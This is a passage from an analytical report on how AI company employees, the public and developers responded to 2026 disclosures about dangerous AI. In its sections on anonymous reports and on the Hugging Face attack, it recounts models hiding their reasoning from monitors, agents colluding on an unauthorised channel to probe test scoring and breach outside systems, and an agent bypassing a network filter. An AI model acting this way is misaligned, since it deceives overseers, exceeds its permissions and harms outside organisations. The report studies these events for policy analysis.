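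The letter warns that AI research may soon become largely automated and move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this research, but does not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

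The signatories' employers largely agreed with them. Anthropic supported the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 2024 letter, by contrast, had asked the companies themselves to make concessions.

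Signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

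Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, objected that the wording hid how serious the danger was. A phrase like "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepts that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less senior signatories. That is probably right, but the ambiguity also means that a signature reveals little about how dangerous the signatory thinks AI is.

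### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of LinkedIn users who list each company as their employer.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough estimates. LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. They also include recruiters and salespeople who may know little about the models, so the share among researchers is probably higher. For Google, the signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, while the staff count appears to cover only DeepMind, so the 1.9 per cent figure is probably too high.

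Some staff may not have seen the letter before it launched, so a low share of signatories does not mean that everyone else disagreed. But AI employees can act together in far greater numbers. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. The company's future and their own equity were at stake, and each could see that nearly everyone else was signing.

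The same headcount puts the growth between the two safety letters in proportion. Four current OpenAI employees signed in 2024, and 350 had signed by the evening of the 2026 launch, almost ninety times as many. As shares of the workforce, the figures are

4 ÷ 770 ≈ 0.5% and 350 ÷ 10,473 ≈ 3.3%

so the share rose about sixfold. The true rise was probably larger, because OpenAI is likely to have had more than 770 employees by June 2024. Still, much of the increase in signatures came from the company's growth.

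### Talking to journalists anonymously

AIWI also collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took concerns to journalists. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, OpenAI staff revealed that the company had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it.

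Anonymous disclosures tend to be more specific than what people say under their own names. An employee who says publicly that AI might kill everyone is stating an opinion, which her employer may tolerate. If she says that the company tested the wrong version of a model, she is revealing confidential information and could lose her job. Some of the most useful facts therefore come from anonymous sources, but readers can't judge those sources' positions or motives.

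Anonymity can also fail. AIWI reports that in February 2026, OpenAI's security team was using a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out which employees could have seen leaked information.

Mills (2026) reported the broadest anonymous warning on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said some models had hidden their reasoning or invented misleading explanations for the people monitoring them, and had been difficult or impossible to control in tests.

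Her sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees also said that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic's point is a good objection to the proposal to keep models internal, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

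The report is evidence that serious doubts exist at both companies, but two dozen sources can't show how many employees share them, and some of the sources may not have been employees at all. The report drew attention in Congress, where Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That would require them to give up the anonymity that had let them speak.

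### Speaking under one's own name

AIWI found that each of its six named cases led to some change at the company. Google ended Project Dragonfly after Poulson resigned. Microsoft updated some safety features of its image generator after Shane Jones complained about violent and sexualised pictures, but kept the product on the market.

The personal results for the six varied more. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

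The success rate in AIWI's 22 cases is not a reliable guide to a new whistleblower's chances. AIWI chose these cases, named and anonymous, from more than 70, and the rest may have achieved less. It also relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their accounts. Several of the named cases have little to do with frontier models. Frances Haugen, for example, disclosed documents about harm from Facebook's products.

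Some employees speak openly and keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026 he replied to a colleague who had just resigned, writing that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

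### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and said that "neither company is acting responsibly".

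Coxon predicted that companies under pressure to race will eventually cut corners. He did not reveal a hidden test result or a broken rule, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. Because his prediction depends on what he expects other people to do, his inside knowledge supports it less than it would support a claim about something he had witnessed.

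Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have started to vest two months later. He therefore had no stake in raising the company's value by making its technology sound powerful.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon urged researchers at other companies to "call for different conditions". He thought that slowing the race might require agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some improvements to models. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon may have hastened those statements, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and Altman had talked about pacing development within two days of its launch, so both were moving in that direction without him.

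On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He asked for a slowdown in frontier AI development so that scientists could work on controlling the models (*'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, The Korea Times). The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems, which he thought might help in the short term but would probably not be enough.

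The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit sent nobody. The speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company welcomed "smart regulation", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

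When asked about the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Another of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers part of any fine resulting from their report.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years. He had worked on disclosure, leading the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major models. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he had posted a month before news of his departure that things at OpenAI were changing by the day, but that he did not know whether they were changing fast enough.

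Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* summarises the essay in *The Atlantic* in which he explained his decision. He thought OpenAI's culture began with optimism about solving problems as they arose, and that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He asked AI companies to use more safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

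Robinson had considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he concluded that his team was too busy with current models to manage it, and that companies also needed outside pressure. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

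Critics have alleged that some of the public resignations are part of a coordinated effort to spread distrust of AI and invite regulation, which the people accused deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but said that the decision to speak was his own. If the resignations were coordinated, the claims could still be true, but five people who resign together after persuading one another provide less evidence than five who reach the same conclusion separately.

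Most people who leave AI companies are not protesting. Mint lists ten senior people who left OpenAI in 2026, including its chief revenue, operating and marketing officers. Fortune (2025) reported a venture capital firm's estimate that OpenAI had kept 67 per cent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic. Nearly all of the OpenAI recruits who left did so without a public warning.

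Some of them may have been protesting quietly. In the same report, engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. They might have moved because they thought Anthropic was more careful about safety or because it offered better pay, and the figures do not distinguish between these motives.

### The case for staying

People who stay often accept that the danger is real, but argue that if one company stops, a less careful rival will build the same technology, so it is better for careful people to be at the front. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI made the point about competition when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", saying that by default it rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. A company at the front can also test the most capable models directly and show its rivals that safeguards work.

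In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. He rejected this reasoning, saying that it takes extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He was hopeful about an agreement between American companies, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more achievable.

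The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies can coordinate. If they cannot, a careful company that stops may only let a careless one take the lead. But if a deal is possible, staff who keep racing because they assume it isn't make it less likely.

The case for staying is also stronger for some jobs than for others. Hubinger's research is meant to make models safer, and Anthropic might struggle to replace him if he left. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by staying he would have contributed to the race he objected to. His departure probably slowed Anthropic very little, since it could hire someone else. His influence came from the attention his resignation received, which Mint reported as more than 125 million views, and the next researcher who resigns may not reach as many people.

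### Why these cases do not give a rate

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many employees received a warning or how many believed it, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a warning leads employees to act. Any estimate depends heavily on which employees are counted. If Mills had exactly 24 sources, all at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would be 0.15 per cent of the two companies' 16,040 employees, as counted on LinkedIn. If only 200 people had worked closely enough with the unreleased models to judge them (an invented figure), and the 24 sources were among them, the share would be 12 per cent.

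None of these sources cover employees who have stayed silent. Some have concluded that the risk is small, others are afraid, and others are pressing their managers in private. A survey could start to distinguish these groups. AIWI and Coventry University have been running an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, with questions about their concerns and what stops them from speaking. It was still open on 4 June 2026, with a report to follow. Participation and every question are optional, so the results may overrepresent those with the strongest views.

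The people with the best information may also be the least free to share it. Employees who work on an unreleased model have seen more secrets than salespeople have, and their managers can more easily trace a leak to them. Former employees may also have signed agreements to stay silent. AIWI repeats an estimate from a post on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI's exit agreements had bound more than 500 people for life, with only five publicly confirmed as released. Altman's assurance about earned shares makes those agreements less threatening.

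The number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" overstates how many people would take a risk. An employee whose chief executive has signed a letter risks little by signing it too, and might even please her manager. A combined count of signatures and resignations would give signing a letter, which takes a minute, the same weight as giving up a career.

### Why more people spoke in 2026

The jump from 13 signatories to more than 1,100 makes the change since 2024 look greater than it was. Later in 2024, over 125 current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. Some of these employees were disagreeing with their own employer.

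The information did become more alarming. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. The breach probably brought in signatures, but if the organisers had time to consult OpenAI about the wording, they must have agreed much of it before the disclosure. Alarm about the breach also can't explain why the share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, where the breach began. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried, and its chief executive's signature may have encouraged them to sign.

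Signing also became less risky once the employers supported the letter. The fall in anonymous signatures fits this explanation, although five current employees in 2024 are a very small comparison group. Still, 267 people withheld their names, so many employees either saw some remaining risk or disliked publicity. Lower risk doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or why people kept talking to journalists after OpenAI began using its own software to trace leaks.

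Employees may also have felt safer acting together. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating for military work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's claim that the government was trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The letter was meant to show employees where the others stood, which is a remedy for the pluralistic ignorance Latané and Darley saw in their smoke-filled room experiment.

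"Pacing the Frontier" launched with 1,134 signatories and had gained only about 190 more by 2 August, a rise of 17 per cent. This suggests that few of the remaining staff had held back only because they feared standing alone. Safety in numbers could still have mattered earlier, since most willing employees may have learned before the launch who else was signing.

More alarming information best explains the resignations, which still required personal sacrifice. The number of people who signed the July letter probably owes more to their employers' support. A letter that asked for something the companies opposed, such as an immediate halt to training, would be a better test of how many employees are willing to act on what they know.

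## How the public, other organisations and AI developers responded to AI disclosures

Most people will never read a system card and instead learn about dangerous AI from headlines, politicians and campaigners. Researchers have tested such messages on tens of thousands of people, but most of this research measured what people believed or said they would support. In one experiment that also measured behaviour, almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but about 3 per cent signed one.

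### Experiments with messages about AI risk

Some critics argue that warnings about AI causing human extinction distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none.

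The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points and could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for testing several hypotheses. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read, and the catastrophic headlines did not consistently reduce concern about those harms. The first experiment also asked about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI, but the article's conclusions are about beliefs.

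Making a danger seem closer may not help much either. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) told three groups of Americans that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and compared them with a group given no date. Overall, the messages increased worry about unemployment, but earlier dates generally did not worry people more than later ones. The messages did not change support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the survey took place in March 2024, and Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation were "stubborn". People have seen much more of what AI can do since then, so their beliefs may now be easier or harder to change.

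The petition figures come from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and jobs. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In the control group, which read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or took away.

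| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly changed people's opinions but did not make them more willing to sign. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but reduced people's willingness to act. A researcher who asked only about policy would have concluded that both statements mobilised people.

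Out of every 1,000 participants, about 430 said they would sign the petition and about 30 did. Some of that gap may be due to the survey's design. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition at the point where people said they would sign, so participants had to click through to another website after finishing the survey. Battiston and colleagues also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they couldn't tell whether any statement led to more signatures.

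When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

These experiments on jobs are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the most extreme dangers seem to mobilise people least. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction came last in every demographic group. A forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a similar result from a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. Among 3,467 British adults, extinction scored lowest for willingness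 to act, at 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour public campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in which message works. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. A sense of being unable to act on the danger could explain the result equally well (see "Psychological barriers between knowing and acting"), since a parent can take a chatbot away from a child but has no obvious way to prevent extinction.

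The researchers also looked at web searches, which are at least a small form of action. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the well-known open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This contrast fits the results of the message tests. However, exposure to the news stories was not randomised, so the search data can't establish that they caused the change.

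A real incident may be more persuasive than a forecast. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who rated messages as they heard them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would respond, and because the attack was only part of the argument, the effect of mentioning it is unclear.

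Even near-unanimous concern is weak evidence of what people will do. Of the 89 people surveyed at the Harvard book event, 96 per cent agreed afterwards that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they were probably more willing to act than most people, but the survey did not measure what they did later.

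### Worried people who keep using AI

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In November, about six in ten of roughly 100,000 voters told the Associated Press that AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls up to 2025 in which about 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. Because these polls asked different questions, they show widespread concern but not whether it grew after the disclosures of 2026.

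Use of AI was growing at the same time, and ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users. This doesn't necessarily mean that people don't mean what they tell pollsters, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and the polls covered American voters. Some of the most worried voters may not use it at all.

Another reason is that one person who gives up ChatGPT hardly reduces a shared risk. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI disaster that would cost each person $1 million, and that the chance falls in proportion to the number of users who leave (invented figures, apart from the number of users). One person's departure is worth this much to her:

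0.01 × (1 ÷ 1,200,000,000) × $1,000,000 ≈ $0.000008

That is less than a thousandth of a cent. She would lose a tool that might save her an hour a week, so she can keep using it and still be seriously worried. If a tenth of all users left together, the same assumptions would make the departure worth

0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

to each of them. She might gladly join such a boycott but never start one. Even this example is generous to boycotts, because people who leave OpenAI may simply move to another developer, and losing a user who pays nothing may save OpenAI money.

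Continued use is better evidence about risks that users can control. If people who read about misbehaving agents still give an agent access to their email and bank accounts, they probably either doubt the danger applies to them or think the convenience is worth the risk. Figures for total weekly users can't show whether anyone has become more careful about granting such access.

### The elections of November 2026

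Voters could act together in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The poll cannot show how many of them were responding to dangerous capabilities, because someone angry about electricity bills near a data centre could give the same answer as someone frightened by a model that breaks into computers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the question as one about data centres alone, and divides the answers into 23 per cent "crucial" and 33 per cent "major".

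Voters could also call more than one issue crucial when the Associated Press surveyed them. About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, and only about a quarter called AI crucial. In exit polls by CBS News (2026), where voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

An August survey of 1,000 American adults found that 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes the reasons respondents gave in their own words.

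| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Worse quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third reason is about AI itself, and it covers any kind of distrust. The survey took place weeks after news of the attack on Hugging Face, so more people might have mentioned disclosures about dangerous models if those had been driving the opposition.

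People who give local reasons for opposing data centres may still be acting on a wider worry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Data centres are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that ordinary people can vote against. By one count, voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them, including bans and moratoriums, though other counts differ slightly. Voting takes little time, and many of these measures had direct legal effects, whereas petitions and protests rely on someone else to act.

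The measures are weak protection against a dangerous model, though, because a developer can build in another state, and a moratorium in Maine doesn't change how anyone tests a model in San Francisco.

It is also uncertain how much data centres helped Democrats. In the August survey, 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But President Trump had strongly promoted data centres, so some voters may have turned against them because they disliked him, which would produce the same association.

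Disclosure may have had more influence on what politicians proposed. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill defines superintelligence to include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The first criterion closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done that summer. But Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

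After the election, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to assess incidents as they happen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to make developers disclose when AI systems help build new models. Disclosures in 2026 may therefore lead to a law requiring more of them, but Trahan's changes were still proposals at the start of December.

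### Organisations that could repair their own systems

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit long-hidden software flaws. This gave software makers, banks and governments a reason to protect themselves, which they can do in ways that voters can't. A maintainer can remove a flaw after learning exactly where it is, but a bank that learns only that AI can now find old flaws doesn't know which of its programs contain them.

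Before the bank is safer, whoever found the flaw must report it, the maintainer must write a patch and the bank must install it. Each step loses something. Suppose that a model finds 1,000 flaws, that maintainers patch 600 of them, and that a typical bank installs 70 per cent of those patches within a month (invented figures). The bank has then removed

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 420

of the flaws. Someone who counted discoveries would more than double the real improvement. Spending is an even less reliable measure, because the bank could buy an expensive monitoring system and leave its old servers unpatched.

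If banks did start installing patches faster after April, the cause could be Anthropic's announcement, but it could also be regulators, insurers, later attacks or announcements about other models. The evidence for disclosure having an effect would be stronger if maintainers who got specific reports from Anthropic made repairs much faster than similar maintainers who had only read the news. Bangladeshi families responded in that way to tests of their own wells.

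Much of Congress's response to AI's cyber capabilities consisted of bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists one that would have a federal standards body write security rules for organisations that use AI agents, and another that would let people hacked by an AI agent sue its operators and developers. Other proposals would help local governments and private operators protect essential services. The firm links the interest in Congress to recent breaches by AI agents, which suggests that actual attacks influenced legislators more than Anthropic's warning that such attacks were possible. The bills had not become law when the firm described them in November.

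### The attack on Hugging Face

The breaches included the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

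| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
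| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood publish reports on the attack |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts preparations for its largest planned training run by lifting the hold on it |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber tests and paused some training for several weeks |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training gets past a network filter and queries an outside chatbot |
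| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses much of the work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible. The disclosure may have prompted OpenAI to check its own agents, though the dates alone can't establish that. If it did, the disclosure was useful because it reached the one company that could stop the agents.

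There is better evidence that the attack changed OpenAI's behaviour in a way that warnings had not. Executives had reportedly heard the two employees' warning about monitoring months earlier, but OpenAI paused training only after the attack. According to *Path to Astra*, the pause covered training to prepare models for release. None of the duties under California's SB 53 described earlier requires a developer to stop training, so the law is unlikely to explain the pause. Commercial interest is harder to rule out, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers.

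The August pause was also short. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The company accepted some delay and extra expense because of the danger, but it did not give up its main product.

Anthropic's case is weak evidence that one company's disclosure can change another's behaviour. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, and announced its pause a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the breaches alone had caused the pause, it might have come sooner. News of OpenAI's failure may have led Anthropic to examine its own tests, as Kolt and colleagues would expect. Alternatively, Anthropic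 might have discovered the breaches through a routine check, or disclosed them because regulators and journalists were asking every developer the same question.

### The September pause and the cancelled release

OpenAI's second pause was broader. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause affected use as well as training.

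News agencies disagreed about the cause of the pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), pointed to the agent that got past the network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents probed US government websites, and noted that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed them. Both explanations start with an incident, though disclosure could have added pressure. However, OpenAI controlled the timing of both the disclosure and the pause, and might have decided on them at the same meeting. Political pressure had also grown since the first pause, because Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

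OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The public learned of the tests from a newspaper after OpenAI had made its decision, so public disclosure is a poor explanation for the decision, which relied mostly on information the company already had.

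The earlier disclosures might still have influenced how OpenAI's leaders interpreted the test results. After the Hugging Face attack, another attack by an OpenAI model would have looked like negligence, and customers might not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. To separate the effect of these pressures from that of a concern for safety, an evaluator would need to know what OpenAI did with similar results before July.

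Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). As with the other pauses, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model would have been ready on time without those concerns.

### A withdrawn pledge and a voluntary accord

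Before these incidents, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

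Competition most likely explains the change, because the new condition depends on competitors. The known breaches came later, so they can't explain it, and a law is unlikely to lead to a weaker promise. The revision would look like an improvement to a reader who considered only disclosure, because it committed Anthropic to telling the public more about the dangers through regular Risk Reports. But it also gave the company more freedom to proceed despite those dangers.

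Anthropic paused some training that summer even without its old pledge. The intrusions into organisations, the attention on Hugging Face and Anthropic's worry about its own security were evidently enough to justify a delay of a few weeks. The delay did not require Anthropic to fall behind a rival for long, which is the situation the February revision addressed.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a White House accord that could be read as a collective response to the summer's disclosures. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reports in *‘Robust Internal Control’: Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

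The incidents probably made some agreement more urgent. In mid-September, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but two weeks later he signed a document about controls and audits. An election was also five weeks away, though, and most voters distrusted AI. The companies had a commercial reason to prefer a voluntary accord, because it could weaken the case for the stricter bills in Congress. But OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September, so not every signatory was simply trying to avoid regulation.

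Signing the accord is closer to a statement of intent than a protective action. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a profitable model because an auditor found a serious fault.

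## Writing a disclosure people can act on, and testing whether they do

OpenAI's first public notice about Astra gave ordinary readers nothing to do. A developer that wants people to act on a warning has to work out what each group of readers could usefully do, and write each group a notice focused on that action.

### Fitting a warning into decisions people already make

*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) makes the same argument as *Full Disclosure*, that information has to become "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both companies and users. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a longer working paper by the same four researchers, describes disclosure as a cycle in which a company publishes information, users notice it and change what they do, and the company notices the change and responds.

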